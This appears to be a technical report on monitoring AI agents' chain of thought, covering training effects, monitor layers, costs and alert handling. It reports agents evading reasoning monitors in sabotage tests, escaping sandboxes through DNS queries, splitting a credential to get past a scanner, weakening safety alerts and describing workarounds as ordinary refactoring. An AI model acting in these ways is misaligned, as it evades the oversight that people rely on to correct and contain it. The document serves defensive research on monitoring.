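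The evidence against this concern comes from models that OpenAI trained with the method or a version of it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the chain of thought almost completely determined whether the model refused, which would be surprising if the fine-tuning had stopped the reasoning from affecting the answer. Redwood Research cites o3's reasoning in the anti-scheming experiment as an example of how readily OpenAI's models describe their intent to misbehave. The reader who raised the concern also guessed that the damage would be small if the fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning, as it does in deliberative alignment. Without the examples, a model's reasoning might carry over the habits of its ordinary answers, which are not much more candid.

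On this evidence, the fine-tuning stage applies a mild form of the same pressure. It seems more likely to remove rare admissions than to disconnect the reasoning from the action. A builder can check for both effects by running the swap test and the monitor's test cases on the model before and after this stage.

Pressure on the reasoning can also make it more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that uses neither a monitor nor labelled examples. It rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the output, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about what the model will do:

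I = H(output | prompt) − H(output | prompt, reasoning).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the agent deletes the folder in half of all runs, the uncertainty without the reasoning is 1 bit. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the action with 90% accuracy, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has removed 0.53 bits.

Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the training also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses.

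In a hybrid, the agent could score well on the reward by ending its reasoning with "so I will delete it" and never giving the reason. That sentence would add nothing for the monitor, which already sees the delete command. A builder who uses the method should test whether the monitor gets better at finding the faulty step, not only at predicting the action.

### How far models can control their reasoning

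A model that can change its chain of thought on request might also be able to hide something in it. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and three universities published CoT-Control, a test of how well models follow instructions about their chain of thought. For example, a tester might ask a model to reason through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome".

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that scores for following instructions about reasoning ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. The same models scored between 37.8% and 69.3% when the instructions were about the final answer. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had already used the word and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most 4 percentage points.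 OpenAI's announcement, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, presented these results as reassuring for safety.

Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. At this length, GPT-5.6 Sol followed it in 16.1% of cases and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The increase appeared on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so GPT-5.4 Thinking's score of 0.3%, which applies to reasoning of 10,000 characters, isn't comparable with Astra's 60.9%.

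OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, which reduced control by more than a factor of ten in the March study. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no grader put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the difference. The increase accompanied a better ability to solve problems without written reasoning. If OpenAI is right about the graders, a developer can hide the reasoning from every grader and still end up with a model that controls its chain of thought.

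OpenAI's November study supports the same conclusion. It found that reinforcement learning can increase control, and that models reason better without writing when their base model predicts text more accurately. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Astra's monitorability also fell when nobody asked it to hide anything. Most of the fall came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence, including more chains of thought that were empty or nearly empty. On several test sets, the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol largely closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length. The gap remained on two sets, one about destructive actions and one about health questions in which the patient expresses an opinion. In these cases, a change to the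 prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed independent of the change.

This is a bad sign for the shared drive case, which involves deletion. On coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra also tended to describe its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment. The argument about the abandoned folder is the same kind of reasoning.

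Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, although some of the gain came from flaws in the tests or clumsier concealment. In sabotage tests where OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing, Astra was much better than its predecessor at evading a monitor that read only the reasoning. It evaded a sensitive monitor that also saw the actions in close to 0% of attempts. But that monitor was set to allow many false alarms, and Astra sometimes kept OpenAI's production system from giving the sabotage the highest priority.

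It is less clear that a model's control over its reasoning itself makes the model harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control with monitorability across twelve models and six monitorability tests, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The paper treated instructions to add something to the reasoning or change its style separately from instructions to leave something out.

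On physics problems where the monitor had to identify the theorems a model used, models better at adding and restyling were easier to monitor (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74), while models better at leaving out a given word were harder to monitor (−0.55). On a test with moral judgements, every kind of control correlated with higher monitorability. On two other tests, most of the correlations were weak.

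With twelve models, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even −0.55 could be due to chance. Nearly all the models also scored close to the maximum or minimum on some tests. The study therefore doesn't show that control is harmless, but it suggests that averaging over all types of instruction gives a poor measure, because the ability to omit information matters most for monitoring and seems to be a separate skill.

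Other results are mixed. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some tests in OpenAI's November study, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* cites work by Haskins and colleagues in which control predicted how much models obscured their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. A sharp rise in control is a good reason to test the monitor further, but measuring control doesn't replace those tests.

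### Shorter reasoning and looped models

Developers also train models to shorten their reasoning to save computation. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that this mostly preserved monitorability, except under very heavy compression. But faithfulness, which they measured by how much the reasoning helped another model predict answers to related questions, fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings.

Most of this loss occurred because the models became less consistent, not because the text left information out. Olmo3-7B originally answered "yes" for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99% of the rest, and named glucose as the deciding factor. After one kind of training, its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level, but it still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor, so a monitor would have read much the same explanation as before.

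The effect on faithfulness varied with the form of the length pressure. A fixed limit, which affects only responses that exceed it, shortened the reasoning by 29% on Olmo3-7B and 42% on Qwen3-8B without reducing faithfulness. Training Olmo3-7B to hit a target length shortened its reasoning by about 70% and roughly halved its measured faithfulness. But rewarding Qwen3-8B for responses that were shorter than others to the same problem cut its reasoning by 65% and slightly improved its faithfulness, so a builder can't choose a method by its design alone.

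Looped models can also compute more without writing more text, because they pass their internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* varied the number of loops in two small models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. When testers told the smaller model to conceal a cue it had used, going from four loops to eight lowered its monitorability from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science problems, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering problems. Neither lower accuracy nor shorter text fully explained the declines.

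On the other five kinds of task, monitorability hardly changed. Looped models were no less monitorable overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Both models in the experiment that varied the number of loops come from one family, and eight loops is twice their default, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models. Still, they suggest that a builder who increases the number of loops after testing a monitor should test the monitor again.

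### What to blind, what to log and when to stop

During reinforcement learning, no grader should receive the chain of thought, whether the grader scores safety, helpfulness or style. Removing the reasoning in shared code, before anything reaches a grader, is safer than relying on each environment to remove it. The monitor that will watch the finished model should have no part in the reward. The builder also needs to keep reasoning out of the answer. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning partly because they sometimes think in their answers, where graders can see those thoughts, and don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers.

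The filter for fine-tuning examples is the exception, because it has to read the reasoning to check whether the model applied the rules correctly. Its instructions can still limit the pressure on the model to write misleading reasoning. The filter should reject reasoning that cites the wrong rule or draws a false conclusion, but keep reasoning in which the model admits a temptation and then obeys the rule.

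The log should contain the exact text that each grader received, along with its score. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of this text. If the reasoning is exposed in 8% of episodes, 100 samples have a 99.98% chance of including at least one of them. At 1.5% the chance is 78%, and at 0.01% it is only 1%. Finding an error that rare with 95% certainty would take about 30,000 samples, so the search should be automatic. Sampling each environment separately makes it easier to find an error confined to a few of them. It also makes sense to take extra samples from the end of training, which can have a particularly strong influence on the model.

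Another of Redwood Research's checks, which can run at scale, is to replace the reasoning in a stored trajectory, leave the actions and answer unchanged, and grade it again. If the scores change by more than they do when an unchanged trajectory is regraded, the reasoning is reaching the grader. For fine-tuning data, the log should also record which model wrote each example and whether a grader had ever seen that model's reasoning.

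Developers can't use the number of alarms to decide when to stop training. The table shows invented results for a saved checkpoint of a model and for two versions of it after further training. Each version attempts the same 10,000 tasks on the shared drive, and the file permissions show which deletions broke the rule.

| Version of the model | Violations | Violations the monitor flags | Catch rate |
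|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Later version that obeys more often | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Later version that reveals less | 180 | 90 | 50% |

The number of correct alarms falls by half in both later versions, and only the catch rate distinguishes the model that improved from the one that became harder to monitor.

The builder should therefore stop the run if this catch rate falls while the false positive rate stays the same. The limit might be a drop of 10 percentage points from the last accepted checkpoint. With 200 violations from each version, the standard error of a difference between 90% and 80% is about 3.5 points, so a drop of this size would be hard to attribute to chance. The builder can then return to the earlier checkpoint and look for the cause. If the builder instead retrains until the score recovers, the score becomes a training target, so the builder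 should keep some test cases unused until the end.

Three measurements take less work than testing the catch rate and can give earlier warning: the share of chains of thought that are empty or contain no safety reasoning, the swap test result, and the model's ability to leave out information on request. The builder should measure this ability at a fixed length of reasoning, since shorter text is easier to control. A change in any of the three is a reason to test the catch rate sooner than planned.

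OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. A builder should set that limit as a number before training starts, because the limit will be harder to enforce once people have a capable model they want to release.

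## Running the monitor: layers, alerts and cost

Once the acting model is in use, its developer must decide which transcripts the monitor reads, how soon it reads them and who responds to an alarm. The best-documented case is the system OpenAI runs on its own agents. It resembles a hybrid, because OpenAI's main reasoning models learn the company's safety policies directly and the monitor reads their reasoning. But the monitor looks for deception and unauthorised actions of every kind rather than specifically for faults in safety reasoning, so its results are evidence about chain-of-thought monitoring in general.

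### Five months of alerts and no catch rate

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how GPT-5.4 Thinking monitored OpenAI's internal coding agents in March 2026. The model read the full record of each session within 30 minutes of its end, gave suspicious cases a category and a severity, and passed them to people. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from unusual or local set-ups, went unmonitored.

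Over five months the monitor read tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI's own testers had provoked the behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed.

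These figures put an upper limit on the false positive rate. Even if there were only ten million transcripts and all 1,000 moderate alerts were false, the rate for those alerts would be about 0.01%. The figures don't give a true positive rate, because nobody knows how many violations there were. If 500 of the alerts were genuine, the same figures would be consistent with the monitor catching 83% of 600 violations or 5% of 10,000.

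The employees' reports are closer to an independent test, since people found those cases without the monitor. But if there were 30 reports, for example, the true miss rate for violations of this kind could still be nearly 10%. The testers' provocations could give a better estimate, because the testers know how many they attempted. The lack of highest-level alerts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the monitor assigned the severities itself.

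OpenAI acknowledged in March that it couldn't yet confidently measure missed violations in open-ended real traffic. Its monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but the company said that test was easier than real use in several respects. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that what the company learns from internal use depends on which failures its monitors can detect.

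The alerts were useful even though the monitor's catch rate was unknown. One agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, at one point building suspicious code in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. Rewording them made such cases rarer but didn't eliminate them.

### From a cheap screen to system logs

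The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in internal cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, according to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology publication. No catch rate would have revealed this gap in coverage. The monitoring system now covers every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers most work with models that OpenAI ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking and all internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

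OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) divides the system into four layers. The early layers use little compute, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

Layer 0 consists of probes on the acting model's activations. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. Because the probes don't read text, they might detect something the model leaves out of its reasoning. OpenAI is still studying whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so the system also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. Frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic goes straight to Layer 1.

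Layer 1 is the layer most like the monitor in a hybrid. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. NDTV Profit reports that, for traffic that skips the probes, this check runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up space in its context window. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart, which matters for agents that work for hours before finishing a turn.

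If this reviewer flags something, an investigating agent examines it in Layer 2. The investigator can read the monitored agent's whole history, look up the purpose of an evaluation and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. That context can resolve a false alarm. For example, an agent that breaks into a server is misbehaving if its task was office work, but it may be following instructions if the task was a hacking exercise. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents that may need a response and another for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

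For sensitive work, Layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and earlier incidents before it alerts a person. This evidence doesn't come from the agent, so it can expose a false statement that the earlier layers accepted. But Layer 3 examines only cases that an earlier layer has flagged. If the agent on the shared drive deleted a folder without writing anything suspicious, the deletion log would prove the violation, but the case might never reach Layer 3. A program that checks every deletion against the file permissions would still catch the violation.

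An invented example shows what each layer contributes. A million transcripts contain 100 violations. The probes flag 10% of all transcripts, including 80 of the violations. A random 5% of the rest also go forward.

| Stage | Harmless transcripts left | Violations left |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 999,900 | 100 |
| Probes and random sample | about 144,900 | 81 |
| Reviewer, which flags 1% of harmless cases and 90% of violations | about 1,450 | 73 |
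| Investigator, which keeps 5% of false alarms and 95% of violations | about 72 | 69 |
| Log check, which keeps 20% of false alarms and 95% of violations | about 14 | 66 |

The investigator and the log check reduce the alerts people receive from about 1,500 to 80, and raise the share that are real from one in 21 to four out of five. They also miss seven more violations. The most misses happen at the start, where 19 violations never reach the reviewer.

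The random sample recovers only one of the 20 violations that the probes missed, so it adds little direct protection, but it is more useful for estimating how many violations the probes miss. With ten million transcripts of the same kind, the probes would miss 200 violations, the sample would contain about ten of them and the reviewer would flag nine. Dividing nine by the sampling rate of 0.05 gives an estimate of 180 missed violations. Chance could easily move the count of nine up or down by three, so the estimate could fall anywhere from 120 to 240, and it leaves out violations that the reviewer also misses. Still, the alert counts from March couldn't provide even this rough estimate. A builder could check the later layers in the same way by having a person read a random share of the cases that the reviewer or the investigator dismissed.

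### A replay and a live detection

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It says that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, partly because it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. Diario TI notes that the October post gives no detection rates, though the post does describe how the system performed on two escapes from isolated environments.

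OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face attack with the new monitors running. The company says the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the real attack breached Hugging Face's systems. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of this result. OpenAI also expanded the system after the incident, so the replay tests it on a case that its designers already knew. The replay also can't show how the security team would have responded to the alert.

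The other case happened during a training run in September. A model used DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI says its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. The company then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment. This is better evidence than the replay, because the designers couldn't have tuned the system to an incident that hadn't happened yet, and a person did respond. But a single detection doesn't show how many similar cases the system missed.

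An earlier replay shows why it matters how a developer grades the misses. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that can work on its own for very long periods. After the model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI put it back into a small set of the same situations with new safeguards, including a monitor that follows the whole course of the work. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. But one miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. A tester who grades misses by their outcome will overestimate a monitor whose misses happened to do no damage.

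METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research tested the version of OpenAI's monitoring in use before the expansion. They found gaps in coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has since closed. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its monitoring during two internal coding tasks, which is a good reason to prevent agents from changing a monitor's settings.

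### What monitoring costs in compute

OpenAI has given two figures for monitoring overhead, which cover different work. In August 2026 it estimated that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is the compute used to run models rather than to change their weights. The overhead varies between training and evaluation workloads. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that this system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators.

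The older figure is from October 2025, when OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total compute in some launches. It covers Safety Reasoner, which judges content and doesn't look for violations in an agent's reasoning.

The percentages also have different denominators. If safety reasoning takes 16% of the total, it adds 19% to everything else, which is close to the August figure of 20%. But 16% was the highest value in a range, while 20% is an estimate for the whole system. Neither figure was measured on a hybrid, and a builder using other models and tasks could get a result far from both.

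A simple model helps to show where the money goes. Monitoring overhead is the monitor's compute as a share of the compute of the model it watches. Suppose that an output token costs five times as much as an input token and that both models charge the same prices. The acting model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and commands. The monitor reads these along with 5,000 tokens of instructions, rules and tool results, then writes 1,000 tokens of its own reasoning and a verdict. The overhead is

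(15,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 5) / (10,000 × 5) = 20,000 / 50,000 = 40%.

This figure leaves out what the acting model reads. If the model also reads 5,000 tokens, the overhead falls to 36%. The overhead would be lower still for an agent that processes large files, as long as the monitor doesn't have to read them too.

Screening saves much more. If the probes pass on 10% of the traffic and a random 5% of the rest is also sent to the monitor, the monitor reads 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14.5% of the transcripts. The overhead falls to 0.145 × 40% = 5.8%, plus whatever the probes add. But screening also reduces the number of violations caught. In the example with a million transcripts, a reviewer that read everything would catch 90 of the 100 violations, while one that read only what was forwarded would catch 73.

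The probes should add little cost, because they reuse numbers the acting model has already computed. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) says that probes detect jailbreaks at orders of magnitude lower cost than language-model classifiers, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use systems that start with probes. If the probes cost a hundredth as much as the monitor, they would add 0.4 percentage points to the 5.8%. A builder who rents the acting model through another company's interface usually can't see its internal activity, and would need a small text classifier instead. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find material about biology or self-harm before Safety Reasoner reviews it.

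How often the monitor checks can matter even more. Suppose the same task takes ten turns, each adding 1,500 tokens to the record. A monitor that rereads the whole record after every turn reads 82,500 tokens in total instead of 15,000. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and the table assumes a tenth of the normal price.

| Checks on a ten-turn task | Overhead |
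|---|---|
| One review at the end, on 14.5% of transcripts | 5.8% plus probes |
| One review at the end, on every transcript | 40% |
| Ten reviews, 1,000 tokens written each time | 265% |
| The same, with the lower price for repeated text | 144% |
| The same lower price, 100 tokens written each time | 54% |

Once the repeated text is cheap, most of the cost comes from what the monitor writes. A short verdict cuts the bill by more than half, but monitors tend to judge better when they reason first. A builder could ask for a short verdict at each turn and let the monitor reason at length only when that verdict is doubtful. Each check can also start a new conversation, which helps against leniency because it leaves out the monitor's earlier verdicts. The lower price still applies, since the monitor's instructions and the record up to that point stay the same and the provider can reuse them.

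OpenAI's 20% lies between the model's results for screened traffic and for traffic that goes straight to the reviewer, roughly as we would expect from a system that uses both routes. But the prices are invented, so the match is weak evidence.

### The people who answer the alerts

Alerts take people's time as well as compute. A thousand alerts in five months come to about seven a day. If each takes a person 20 minutes, that is a little over two hours of work a day. If the system covered 20 million transcripts over the same period with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would produce about 130 false alarms a day, which would take 44 hours to read. This is why OpenAI can justify spending extra compute on an investigating agent.

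False alarms also prevent OpenAI from keeping urgent notifications on around the clock for every workload, according to Diario TI. Notifications are on at all hours only for frontier training. They are limited to working hours for most other traffic and turned off for internal Codex use. A lower false positive rate would save time and let OpenAI respond to alerts from more of its traffic at night.

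An agent could act for 48 minutes before anyone looks if checks are 30 minutes apart, an urgent alert takes 15 minutes to reach someone, and that person needs three minutes to start reading. This is soon enough for some violations. The long-running model that OpenAI described in July took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its results on a public website against its instructions. A check after half an hour could have found it looking for a way out. But a 48-minute delay is far too long for the shared drive, where an agent can delete a folder in seconds.

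A system can shorten the delay by pausing the work without waiting for a person. Some of OpenAI's critical alerts do this. In August the company also set a rule that its teams should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a critical alert was false. By October it was working on making this pause automatic when nobody dismisses the alert in time. If people miss a notification, an automatic pause loses some computing time but keeps the agent from continuing.

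When OpenAI's monitoring flags a case outside the company, the customer often decides what to do, because OpenAI doesn't routinely send these cases to its own reviewers. Where the software supports it, the system pauses the conversation and shows the user what it found. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their security teams. This protects privacy, but the user may be the wrong person to ask. In the shared-drive example, the office manager wants the space and might tell the agent to go ahead. The rule protects the colleague who owns the folder, so the alert should go to that colleague or to somebody responsible for the drive.

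### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A monitor that must approve an action before it runs can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait. Most systems therefore require approval for only some actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach in Codex, where most actions run freely in a sandbox and a separate agent approves or denies those that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

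Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 of which stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex continued in a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. They argue that frequent interruptions are dangerous because they lead users to switch to a mode without restrictions. The example doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions the reviewer should have denied, so it is stronger evidence that the reviewer is convenient than that it is safe.

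The boundary also reduces waiting time. If each review took five seconds, reviewing all 10,000 actions would hold up the work for almost 14 hours, while reviewing 720 would take one hour. For the shared drive, the builder would have to set the boundary at deletions instead, because the agent has permission to change files there and a deletion wouldn't leave the sandbox.

Checking actions one at a time can miss a purpose that only shows across several steps, whichever boundary is chosen. In a case from OpenAI's July report, a scanner blocked the long-running model because a command contained a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces that the scanner didn't recognise and put them back together later. It stated in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step might have looked acceptable to a reviewer that saw nothing else, but a monitor that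 reads the reasoning and the whole sequence could see the purpose. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the entire sequence and can pause the session. Blocking and later review can therefore be used together, and OpenAI listed both blocking safeguards and monitoring among its defences in November.

A builder can decide whether to block a particular type of action by comparing the time blocking is expected to save with the time it is expected to add. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 breaks the ownership rule, the monitor catches 90% of violations, and recreating a lost folder takes eight hours. Blocking then saves 0.001 × 0.9 × 8 hours, or about 26 seconds per deletion. If each deletion waits five seconds for the monitor, and 1% are false alarms that take ten minutes while the agent asks the owner, blocking adds an average of 11 seconds per deletion, so it is worthwhile.

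If deleted folders go to a recycle bin and someone can restore them in ten minutes, blocking saves only about half a second per deletion, and a later review is better. Making an action reversible can therefore do more good than making the monitor faster. But the review has to happen before the bin is emptied, and a recycle bin doesn't help if the violation is sending a confidential file outside the company.

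OpenAI points out that blocking safeguards also limit what it can learn about how its models would behave without them. If the monitor stops the first step of a plan, nobody finds out whether the agent would have asked the owner before taking the second. A builder can recover some of this information by letting blocked cases continue in a copy of the system where actions have no real consequences.

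Blocking has a further disadvantage during training: the monitor's verdict can affect the reward even when no grader sees the reasoning, because an agent earns less if the monitor stops an action it needs to finish its task. Discarding flagged attempts would create a similar pressure, because the agent could then be rewarded for a violation only if the monitor missed it. When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI keeps the sample, leaves the reward unchanged and investigates while training continues, according to NDTV Profit. The drawback is that an agent can earn full reward for a violation the monitor caught, unless the reward itself depends on a check such as the one against the file permissions.
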